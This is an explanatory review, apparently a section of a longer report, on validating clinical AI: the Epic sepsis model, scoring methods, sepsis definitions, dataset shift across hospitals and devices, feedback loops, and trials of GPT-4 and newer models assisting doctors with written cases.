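The first row counts a high score in the model's favor even if staff may have been treating the patient for days. The second row leaves out scores from after the onset of sepsis, which is the usual practice. For the third row, the team looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis.

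Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test at 2:00 and antibiotics at 2:30. The patient's score passes the cut-off at 2:45, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00. In the second row, this counts as a correct warning, 15 minutes early, but in the third it counts as a missed case because the doctor had first acted 45 minutes before the warning. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four items before the patient met the criteria.

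An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The drop from 0.62 probably has two causes. Scores from before the first order cannot reflect clinicians' decisions to test for sepsis or treat it. They are also based on less information overall, because the patient has been in hospital for a shorter time. The median record held 79 laboratory and drug orders when the patient met the criteria but only 22 at the first sign of treatment.

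To separate these effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, and the loss of clinicians' orders cannot explain this because the model never used them. Epic's model dropped by 0.15. By this rough comparison, more than half of that fall comes from having less data and a harder task, and the rest may come from Epic's reliance on what clinicians had done. When Kamran and colleagues grouped patients by the amount of data in their records, Epic's model still did worse before treatment than before the criteria in every group, although the gap was smaller where there was more data.

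The AUROC also depended on the type of order. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture reduced it to 0.53, while counting only those from before fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, but give fluids for many reasons. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the team suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The evidence on version 1 fits well with the argument that AI gives clinicians information they already have.

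### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic also lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters, including emergency department visits, at four US health systems that had made this adjustment: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare (six hospitals in Georgia), and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients. The data came from after each system switched to version 2.

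The researchers first counted scores up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then counted only scores up to clinician recognition, defined as the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. To compare the systems, they set each one's score threshold to flag 60% of its patients with sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
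| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median hours from alert to clinician recognition | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Moving the cut-off to the time clinicians recognised sepsis reduced the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every health system, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria. The comparison is slightly biased towards version 2, because it had been adjusted to local patients and staff could see its alerts.

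Most alerts were still false. At a PPV of 13%, staff at Michigan would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, as in the 2021 test, although version 2 would find a larger share of the cases. The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity also varied widely between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

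The warning times in the table are medians for patients whom the model flagged correctly, and individual times varied widely. At Oregon, a quarter of these patients had practically no warning before a clinician acted, and another quarter had more than 42 hours. An alert almost two days before the first order may have had little to do with the infection that followed.

The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, where the share was highest, flagging 60% of the remaining cases amounts to flagging about 42% of all cases.

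### How far version 2 echoes clinicians

Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians had placed their orders, which rules out the strongest form of the argument, that the model only repeats those orders. But a clinician's suspicion can show up in the record before the first culture or antibiotic, as it does in the nurses' entries that CONCERN relies on, and version 2 uses nursing assessments, procedures and drugs as inputs. A doctor may also suspect sepsis for an hour before ordering anything, so suspicion may begin much earlier than the first order.

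Live alerts can also distort accuracy estimates, because they may prompt the orders that researchers use to mark both recognition and sepsis itself. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsens around the same time. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason. The patient then counts as a case of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct and early. Without the alert, the doctor might have ordered nothing, and the same high score would have counted as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They think the effect is probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions and staff were already receiving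 alerts from version 1. The second reason is weaker, since version 1's alerts could have had the same effect.

The definition can also make the model look worse than it is. An alert would be most valuable for a patient whose sepsis everyone has overlooked, but if nobody orders antibiotics, that patient is counted as not having sepsis and the correct alert is counted as false.

A silent test avoids the problem of live alerts because clinicians never see the scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 this way in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. They had trained it on the group's own records. Its AUROC was 0.89 with a sepsis definition similar to the one Wong and colleagues used, so live alerts cannot be the main reason for version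 2's high accuracy.

The silent test gives weaker evidence on whether the model detects sepsis before clinicians do. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy under this definition when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. But the definition already timed sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic, so this restriction could hardly change the result. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A separate measure of precision, which rises when sepsis is more common, went up at the same time, so the mix of patients may have changed too. In the Michigan data, a lactate order was the first sign of treatment in 47% of stays with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinical recognition. The best evidence in the model's favour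 is that the loss before cultures and antibiotics was small under a definition that times sepsis from signs of illness instead of orders.

High accuracy across a whole hospital can also come from easy comparisons. About 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who went home. Ranking a person with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia and low blood pressure raises the AUROC but doesn't help a doctor. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, and the model would have had to flag 36% of them to catch 69% of those with sepsis. Neither study had clinicians estimate the risk themselves, which would directly test whether the model added information they lacked. Knack and colleagues did this with a different model in an emergency department and found that the doctors were more accurate than the model.

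### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can make hundreds of predictions for one patient, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Most of the AUROCs above come from patient-level scoring, in which each stay gets a single score, usually the highest. In prediction-level scoring, researchers check whether sepsis followed each prediction within a set time, such as eight hours.

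A patient's score might pass the cut-off ten times on her first day, stay low for two days, and pass it once more three hours before she develops sepsis. She counts as one success at the patient level, but as one correct warning and ten false alarms at the prediction level, which is much closer to what her nurses experienced.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both methods to the same 31,951 encounters at three Boston-area hospitals, where version 2 was running silently without local adjustment. At the patient level, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each correct one. The prediction-level analysis covered every hour of the stay. For each hour, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the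 next eight, then averaged the results. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

Tuttle and colleagues explain why patient-level scoring overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the hours before onset, which nobody can identify in advance, and ignores earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score from the whole stay, but most of these stays are short. At the Boston hospitals, their median length was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm.

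Wong and colleagues also reported prediction-level results, which showed a smaller fall in accuracy. The AUROC for sepsis within the next four hours was 0.75 to 0.86, but staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The smaller fall may be due partly to local adjustment and partly to the method, since the Boston team compared patients at the same hour of their stay.

Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one, to spare staff repeated interruptions. At the four health systems, a simulated eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. In Boston, it reduced the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early in their stay. Muting after such an alarm can suppress the correct alert that would have followed.

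Patient-level scoring does not always make a model look more accurate. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 stays in Berlin intensive care units. Patient-level and prediction-level scoring gave similar AUROCs of about 0.67. When the researchers limited the observation time of patients without sepsis to that of comparable patients with sepsis, the patient-level AUROC rose by 0.08. A longer stay produces more scores, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

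This may help explain why version 1's AUROC fell slightly below 0.5 in the study by Kamran and colleagues. Half of their patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and most had received a relevant order before then. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the researchers took the highest score from the whole stay, as their description suggests, many patients without sepsis had far more chances to reach a high score. Version 2 had its best results at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median encounter without sepsis lasted about five hours. The gap between 0.47 for version 1 and 0.80 to 0.90 for version 2 therefore overstates the improvement. Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both versions on the same patients.

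### Who has sepsis, and when it starts

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to the hospital record. Dutta and colleagues compared three sets of rules on the same patients and model scores. Most researchers use the Sepsis-3 definition, and the hospitals had trained the model on it. SEP-1 is the basis for quality reporting to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the third, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis across the population.

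| Definition | Clock starts at | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | First culture or antibiotic | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | First of culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The number of patients counted as having sepsis varied by a factor of 2.5 across definitions, and no definition gave the best result on every measure. SEP-1 had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3 because it counted fewer than half as many patients as having sepsis. About one alert in nine would be correct under Sepsis-3, and about one in 17 under the Adult Sepsis Event. Differences in definition also make studies of version 1 harder to compare. Dutta and colleagues cite a test that relied on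 diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, against Michigan's 0.63. Some of the remaining variation comes from the hospitals themselves. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common.

The start time matters as much as the diagnosis, because a warning is early only if it comes before treatment should begin. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues asked 153 clinicians at three US medical centres to read descriptions of eight real cases and choose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). On this evidence, a model that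 predicts Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would prompt treatment three hours later than clinicians recommend. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median warning before onset was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth.

Clinicians on real wards don't seem to act so early. In the Michigan data, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. The two studies use different definitions, and a clinician reading a written case has more time to think than one looking after a full ward. Even so, the difference in timing suggests that some patients get antibiotics later than clinicians would recommend on reflection. If so, even an alert that came later than ideal could help by drawing attention to a patient whose illness a doctor would recognise on a closer look.

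### Hours of warning and treatment

In all these studies, researchers compared scores with patient records, but never compared similar patients treated with and without the alerts. The median warning of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before sepsis was recognized is therefore time that staff could have used, but it does not show that anyone was treated sooner or survived because of it. In the studies with live alerts, researchers could not know when clinicians would have ordered cultures or antibiotics without the software. In the studies where the software ran silently, staff could not have acted on the scores.

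Earlier treatment may also help some patients much more than others. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* covered 34,087 patients at several hospitals and used two models to sort them by their likelihood of sepsis and of shock. The models classed about 40% as having only possible sepsis. Very few of these patients developed it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. Patients with probable sepsis and a high risk of shock had a high death rate, and the best time to treat them remains unclear. Two sepsis alerts with the same AUROC and median warning time could therefore affect survival differently, depending on which of these patients they flagged early.

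## Why a model's accuracy and usefulness change between hospitals and over time

Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to flag 60% of its sepsis patients with version 2 of the Epic model, while Emory needed a cut-off of 37. Clinical models of every kind have this problem, because developers build them on data from one set of patients, machines and clinical practices, and hospitals then use them on data from another. Researchers call this difference dataset shift. They look for its effects through external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a place or time that the development data did not cover.

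A shift can make a model worse at ranking patients by risk, which lowers its AUROC. It can also worsen the model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, without changing the ranking. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients it gives a 10% risk will have the condition. When calibration is poor, a cut-off that suited one hospital can flag far too many or far too few patients at another.

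### How common the condition is

PPV falls when a condition is rarer, as in the earlier example of the invented ward. Suppose two hospitals use the same alert, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. At the first, 7% of patients have the condition, so among 1,000 patients the alert correctly flags 42 and wrongly flags 93, a PPV of 31%. At the second, only 2% have it, so the alert correctly flags 12 and wrongly flags 98, a PPV of 11%. Staff at the second hospital answer 110 alerts instead of 135 but find fewer than a third as many cases.

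The relationship is simpler in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after an alert = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by 0.6/0.1, or 6, at both hospitals, but those odds start at 0.075 at one and 0.020 at the other. For the second hospital to match the first's PPV of 31% without missing more cases, the specificity there would have to rise from 90% to about 97%.

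Risk scores go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model built at the first hospital correctly gives a patient a 10% risk. A patient at the second hospital with the same pulse, blood results and age gets the same score, but their actual risk is only about 3% if the disease looks the same in both places. A doctor there who trusts the score and treats at 10%, the threshold in the earlier sepsis example, will treat patients whom the drugs are more likely to harm than help.

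Real hospitals can differ far more than this. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34% of the X-rays counted as positive, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on Mount Sinai's images had a PPV of 48% there and 1.4% at the NIH, even with the cut-off reset at each place to catch 95% of cases. The specificity also fell, from 43% to 18%. But if it had stayed at 43%, the PPV at the NIH would still have been about 2%, so the difference in prevalence explains nearly all of the drop in PPV.

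Differences between patients can also affect how well a model ranks them by risk. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death within two weeks. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round. When the team moved a model trained at community hospitals to academic hospitals, its AUROC for patients aged 65 or older fell by 0.05. The team suggests this may be because community hospitals admit more people from nursing homes.

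### Machines and recording habits

Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from how the disease was labeled in each hospital's data. In the Mount Sinai data, an X-ray was labeled positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used.

A model's accuracy also depends on the equipment. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites that used machines from three manufacturers. With the same cut-off for every machine, the software flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines, although the two groups of women were similar and radiologists had found cancer at about the same rate in both. The software would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers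 that radiologists found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images. According to a company executive, the developers had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

A model's results can change when a hospital switches to a newer machine from the same manufacturer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 women from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The model would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine for further tests, and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one.

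### A model that recognises the hospital

Developers often respond to such differences by training a model on data from several hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The network did better on the mixture because it could identify which hospital an image came from. Many of the patient pairs used to calculate the mixture's AUROC compare a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai with a patient without it at the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the image and assigned each patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these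 two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

An experiment confirmed this explanation. The team built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on the two hospitals' images but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap is large. Pooling data from hospitals with different pneumonia rates can therefore raise a model's test score on those hospitals' images while making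 it less accurate elsewhere.

A model can be accurate at many hospitals and still be useless if it relies on a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a tube into the chest. A model might learn to detect the tube. It could then pass external validation elsewhere, because doctors use the same treatment at other hospitals too, but it would find only patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and miss a new patient in an emergency department who has no tube yet.

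### Changing practice

A model can also become less accurate over time at the hospital where it was built. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested a model that identifies COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on images similar to its training data, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a set that continued to January 2022.

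A model's accuracy can also change when doctors order tests differently. At one of the Toronto hospitals, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12 after these changes. However, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

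A model's cut-off can become outdated even when the model still ranks patients accurately, as happened with Google's mammography model. Kelly and colleagues set the cut-off mainly on images from around 2016, then ran the model silently at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. The researchers attribute the cut-off's poorer fit to new machines, a different mix of women and human readers who had become more selective.

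### When a model changes what it predicts

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that researchers use to check it. For example, a model may predict who will get HIV so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the people it flagged don't get infected, and its predictions look wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without any alerts. A model flags 100 patients, including 30 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value (PPV) is 30%. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of the 30 deteriorations. Now only 35 patients deteriorate, 15 of whom the model flagged, so its measured sensitivity falls to 43% and its measured PPV to 15%, even though the model predicts risk as well as before.

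Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this on a published model that uses hospital records. As they made treatment after an alert more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although nothing about the model had changed. They also derived a correction, which for the PPV amounts to

true PPV = observed PPV + (share of all patients spared the outcome) / (share of all patients flagged)

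In the example, that is 15% + 1.5%/10%, or 30%. The number of patients the alerts spared is hard to estimate, because nobody observes what would have happened to them without treatment. The method also applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it does not suit alerts based on a score that is recalculated every 15 minutes.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model as a "victim of its own success" when doctors act on its predictions and prevent the deaths it predicted, which makes it look less accurate. Conversely, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the death makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after a hospital starts using it and still harm patients, and that a fall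 in its ability to rank patients by risk (measured by AUROC) may be a sign of benefit. A hospital that retires a model because its AUROC has dropped could therefore be giving up one that helps patients.

### Schizophrenia models that failed in new trials

Sometimes a model fails on new patients because it never found a real pattern. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from 1,513 patients in five international trials of antipsychotic drugs. They predicted who would be in remission after four weeks from 217 facts about each patient, such as symptoms, age and blood results. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5.

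| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients the model learned from | 0.72 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Models trained on one trial and tested on another predicted better than chance in only three of 20 pairings. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the data lacked important information such as social circumstances, or that outcomes depended on how each trial recruited and treated people. But two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within a single trial, when the model was tested on patients it had not been trained on, so differences between trials can explain only the remaining third.

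Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that differences between trials may not have mattered at all. They think the models picked up noise because they had too many predictors for the number of patients. Using 33 predictors and 18 trials from the same source, they reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60 with only 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. On three further trials, it rose to 0.68. Adding 104 random variables to one type of model lowered its average balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53. When they held out each trial in turn, the result for 16 of the 18 was within the range expected from holding out a random mixture of patients.

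Their result may be slightly inflated, because they chose the 33 predictors partly for their promise in earlier analyses. However, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports similar figures. Its models of remission were trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 with a first episode of psychosis, and they reached 64% to 66% accuracy in the other group. Such models can therefore work for new patients, but they are wrong for about a third of them. The remedy for the original failure depends on its cause. A model that has learned noise needs fewer predictors or more patients, and adjusting it to a new hospital will not help.

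### Language models far from their training text

Developers train large language models mostly on text from richer, English-speaking countries, so the models' advice may be worse elsewhere. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Kenya. Nurses from three counties wrote thousands of clinical scenarios, and 51 Kenyan doctors and five models, including OpenAI's o3, answered them. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians then rated the answers to 507 scenarios from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

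The models scored higher than the doctors in nine of 11 areas. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models 4.25 to 4.72. The models also scored higher for attention to regional, cultural and resource constraints, with o3 averaging 4.86 and the doctors 4.33.

This is good evidence that the models' medical knowledge carries over to Kenyan primary care, but the conditions favoured the models. The doctors, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience, wrote by hand in a workshop and took about 10 to 15 minutes per case. The models were told they were advising a community nurse in Kenya. Everything was in English, the language of Kenyan nursing education, and Mwaniki and colleagues note that language models do worse in African languages. A written case also includes the facts a nurse thought relevant, which a real patient may describe in another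 language or not mention at all.

### The same accuracy with different benefits

Correct advice can also be impossible to follow. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that recommending a drug does not help if the rural clinic does not stock it. A model can therefore remain accurate in a new place without providing the same benefit.

Suppose three hospitals use the same alert with the same accuracy, each gets 100 correct alerts a year, and earlier treatment saves one in 25 of the patients it reaches.

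| | Response team free | No response team at night | Patients already closely watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New to staff | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Staff act in time | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Deaths averted | 1.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The hospital without a night team and the one that already watches its patients closely get the same small benefit from the model, but for different reasons. Hiring a night team would help the first but not the second, and a better model would do little for either. An external validation would give the same result at all three hospitals.

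The mammography study shows how the benefit of a model could differ between screening services. Among women attending their first screening, who have no earlier images for comparison, Google's model would have recalled 7.1% and the first human reader 11.8%, and the model found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, the model recalled more than the readers did. A service with many first-time attenders would therefore gain more from the model. The gain would also depend on staffing. In a simulation, replacing the second human reader with the model cut total reading time by 32% but increased the number of reads needed to settle disagreements by 60%. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not settle disagreements, so a service short of senior readers might gain little.

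Accurate predictions can go unused for years. *Prediction without intervention* makes this criticism of models that predict missed appointments. After fifteen years, these models have still not solved the problem of getting patients to follow through with their care.

### Testing and adjusting a model locally

A hospital can find many of these problems before a model affects anyone by running it silently on its own patients. Kelly and colleagues found the excessive recall rates this way in about two weeks. Measuring accuracy takes longer because serious conditions are rare. Over about two months, the two London services screened 9,266 women in the study and found 73 cancers. The researchers estimate that confirming the model's sensitivity to within five percentage points would take 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of women. They used the recall rate as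 an early substitute. But the recall rate can also rise because more women have cancer, so a rise alone doesn't show that the model has gone wrong.

The easiest fix is to change the cut-off. After the London researchers did so, the model's recall rate fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service and from 12.3% to 10.0% at the other. The target was no more than two points above the first reader's rate, which was 4.7% at both, so the second service still missed it by more than three points. In the Swiss study, using a separate cut-off for each type of machine reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught slightly more cancers. On the Philips machines, sensitivity rose from 66% to 77%, still below the radiologists' 94%. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may be unsuitable for the software. Their adjusted figures are probably optimistic, since they chose each cut-off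 on the same mammograms they used to test it.

Recalibration goes further by changing the risk assigned to each score. To do it correctly, a hospital has to know what has shifted. It should keep the higher risks if scores have risen because more patients are ill, but lower them if scores have risen because a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites an experiment in which mistaking one kind of shift for the other made calibration worse.

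If the model's ranking of patients has deteriorated, the hospital needs to train the model further on its own data, which researchers call fine-tuning. Subasri and colleagues found that fine-tuning by type of hospital improved accuracy at six of the seven Toronto hospitals. Community hospitals gained most from a model first trained only on community hospitals, with an AUROC 0.05 higher. But adding more community patients to the training data made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.

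### Why validation has to be repeated

An adjusted model can drift again. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, warn that a model that predicts deaths accurately today may be obsolete in five years as guidelines change. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, adds that even strong external validation does not guarantee long-term safety, and recommends regular retesting on new patients. On this view, a validation result describes how a model performed at a particular place and time.

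Hospitals can watch for drift without waiting for outcomes. The Toronto team used a statistical test to check whether the model's predictions over the latest 14 days differed from its predictions on older data. The test detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Updating the model whenever the test detected a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. Compared with leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic, it raised the AUROC by a reported 0.44. A gain that large would mean the unchanged model had fallen to 0.56 or below, close to guessing, so other hospitals should not expect a similar gain.

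However, a change in the data does not always make a model less accurate. A hospital that updates its model after every detected shift may do harm, because a model trained on a few recent weeks can lose what it learned earlier. The updated model may also learn from outcomes that its own alerts have changed. Ansari and colleagues discuss withholding the alerts from a few randomly chosen patients and measuring accuracy in them, which is a cleaner check. They point out that this becomes hard to defend ethically once clinicians rely on the alerts.

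*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, reports that people who work with these models commonly see them fail on new groups of patients. The "responsibility vacuum" in its title means that it is unclear who should check for such failures. The software also changes. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, companies regularly update mammography models that regulators have cleared, so a hospital may no longer be running the version it validated.

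## Experiments in which clinicians judged written cases with AI help

A hospital that runs a model without showing doctors its output can measure the model's accuracy on local patients, but not whether local doctors would take its advice. To find that out, researchers have to show the advice to some clinicians and withhold it from others. The simplest way is to use vignettes, which are short written cases describing past or invented patients. Researchers ask clinicians what is wrong with each patient or what they would do next, and decide at random who gets help from the AI. Experienced doctors usually grade the answers without knowing who had that help.

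Researchers can score every answer, so an experiment with written cases can work with 50 doctors and an hour of their time, whereas a trial that counts deaths may need hundreds of thousands of patients. Researchers can also plant mistakes in the AI's advice to see whether clinicians notice, which would be unethical with real patients. And they can have the AI answer the cases alone, which shows whether the clinicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

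These experiments test whether the advice is new to the clinician and whether it changes the decision, which are two of the six links between an AI output and a benefit to the patient. They assume that the advice arrives in time and that somebody reads it.

### Two trials of GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US doctors in late 2023. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through OpenAI's chatbot. Each doctor had an hour for up to six difficult cases. The cases described real patients and came from an unpublished collection, so the model could not have seen them in training. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part.

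Goh and others then ran a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), with 92 doctors and five cases about management, which means choosing tests and treatments. Management decisions often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, but order only repeat scans if the patient has little time left to live.

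| | Diagnosis (median score) | Management (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Estimated gain for doctors from GPT-4 | 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores. The confidence interval rules out a large gain from access but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than doctors without access to it.

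In the management trial, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores. The doctors who had it took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers. Longer answers tended to score higher, partly because graders gave credit for good ideas and took nothing off for bad ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. GPT-4 helped doctors think of more good steps, but graders judged that 7.7% of the answers written with it could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

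### Newer models against doctors

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median score on the diagnostic cases was 97%, which was not significantly better than GPT-4's or the doctors' because there were only six cases. On the management cases it scored 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without it.

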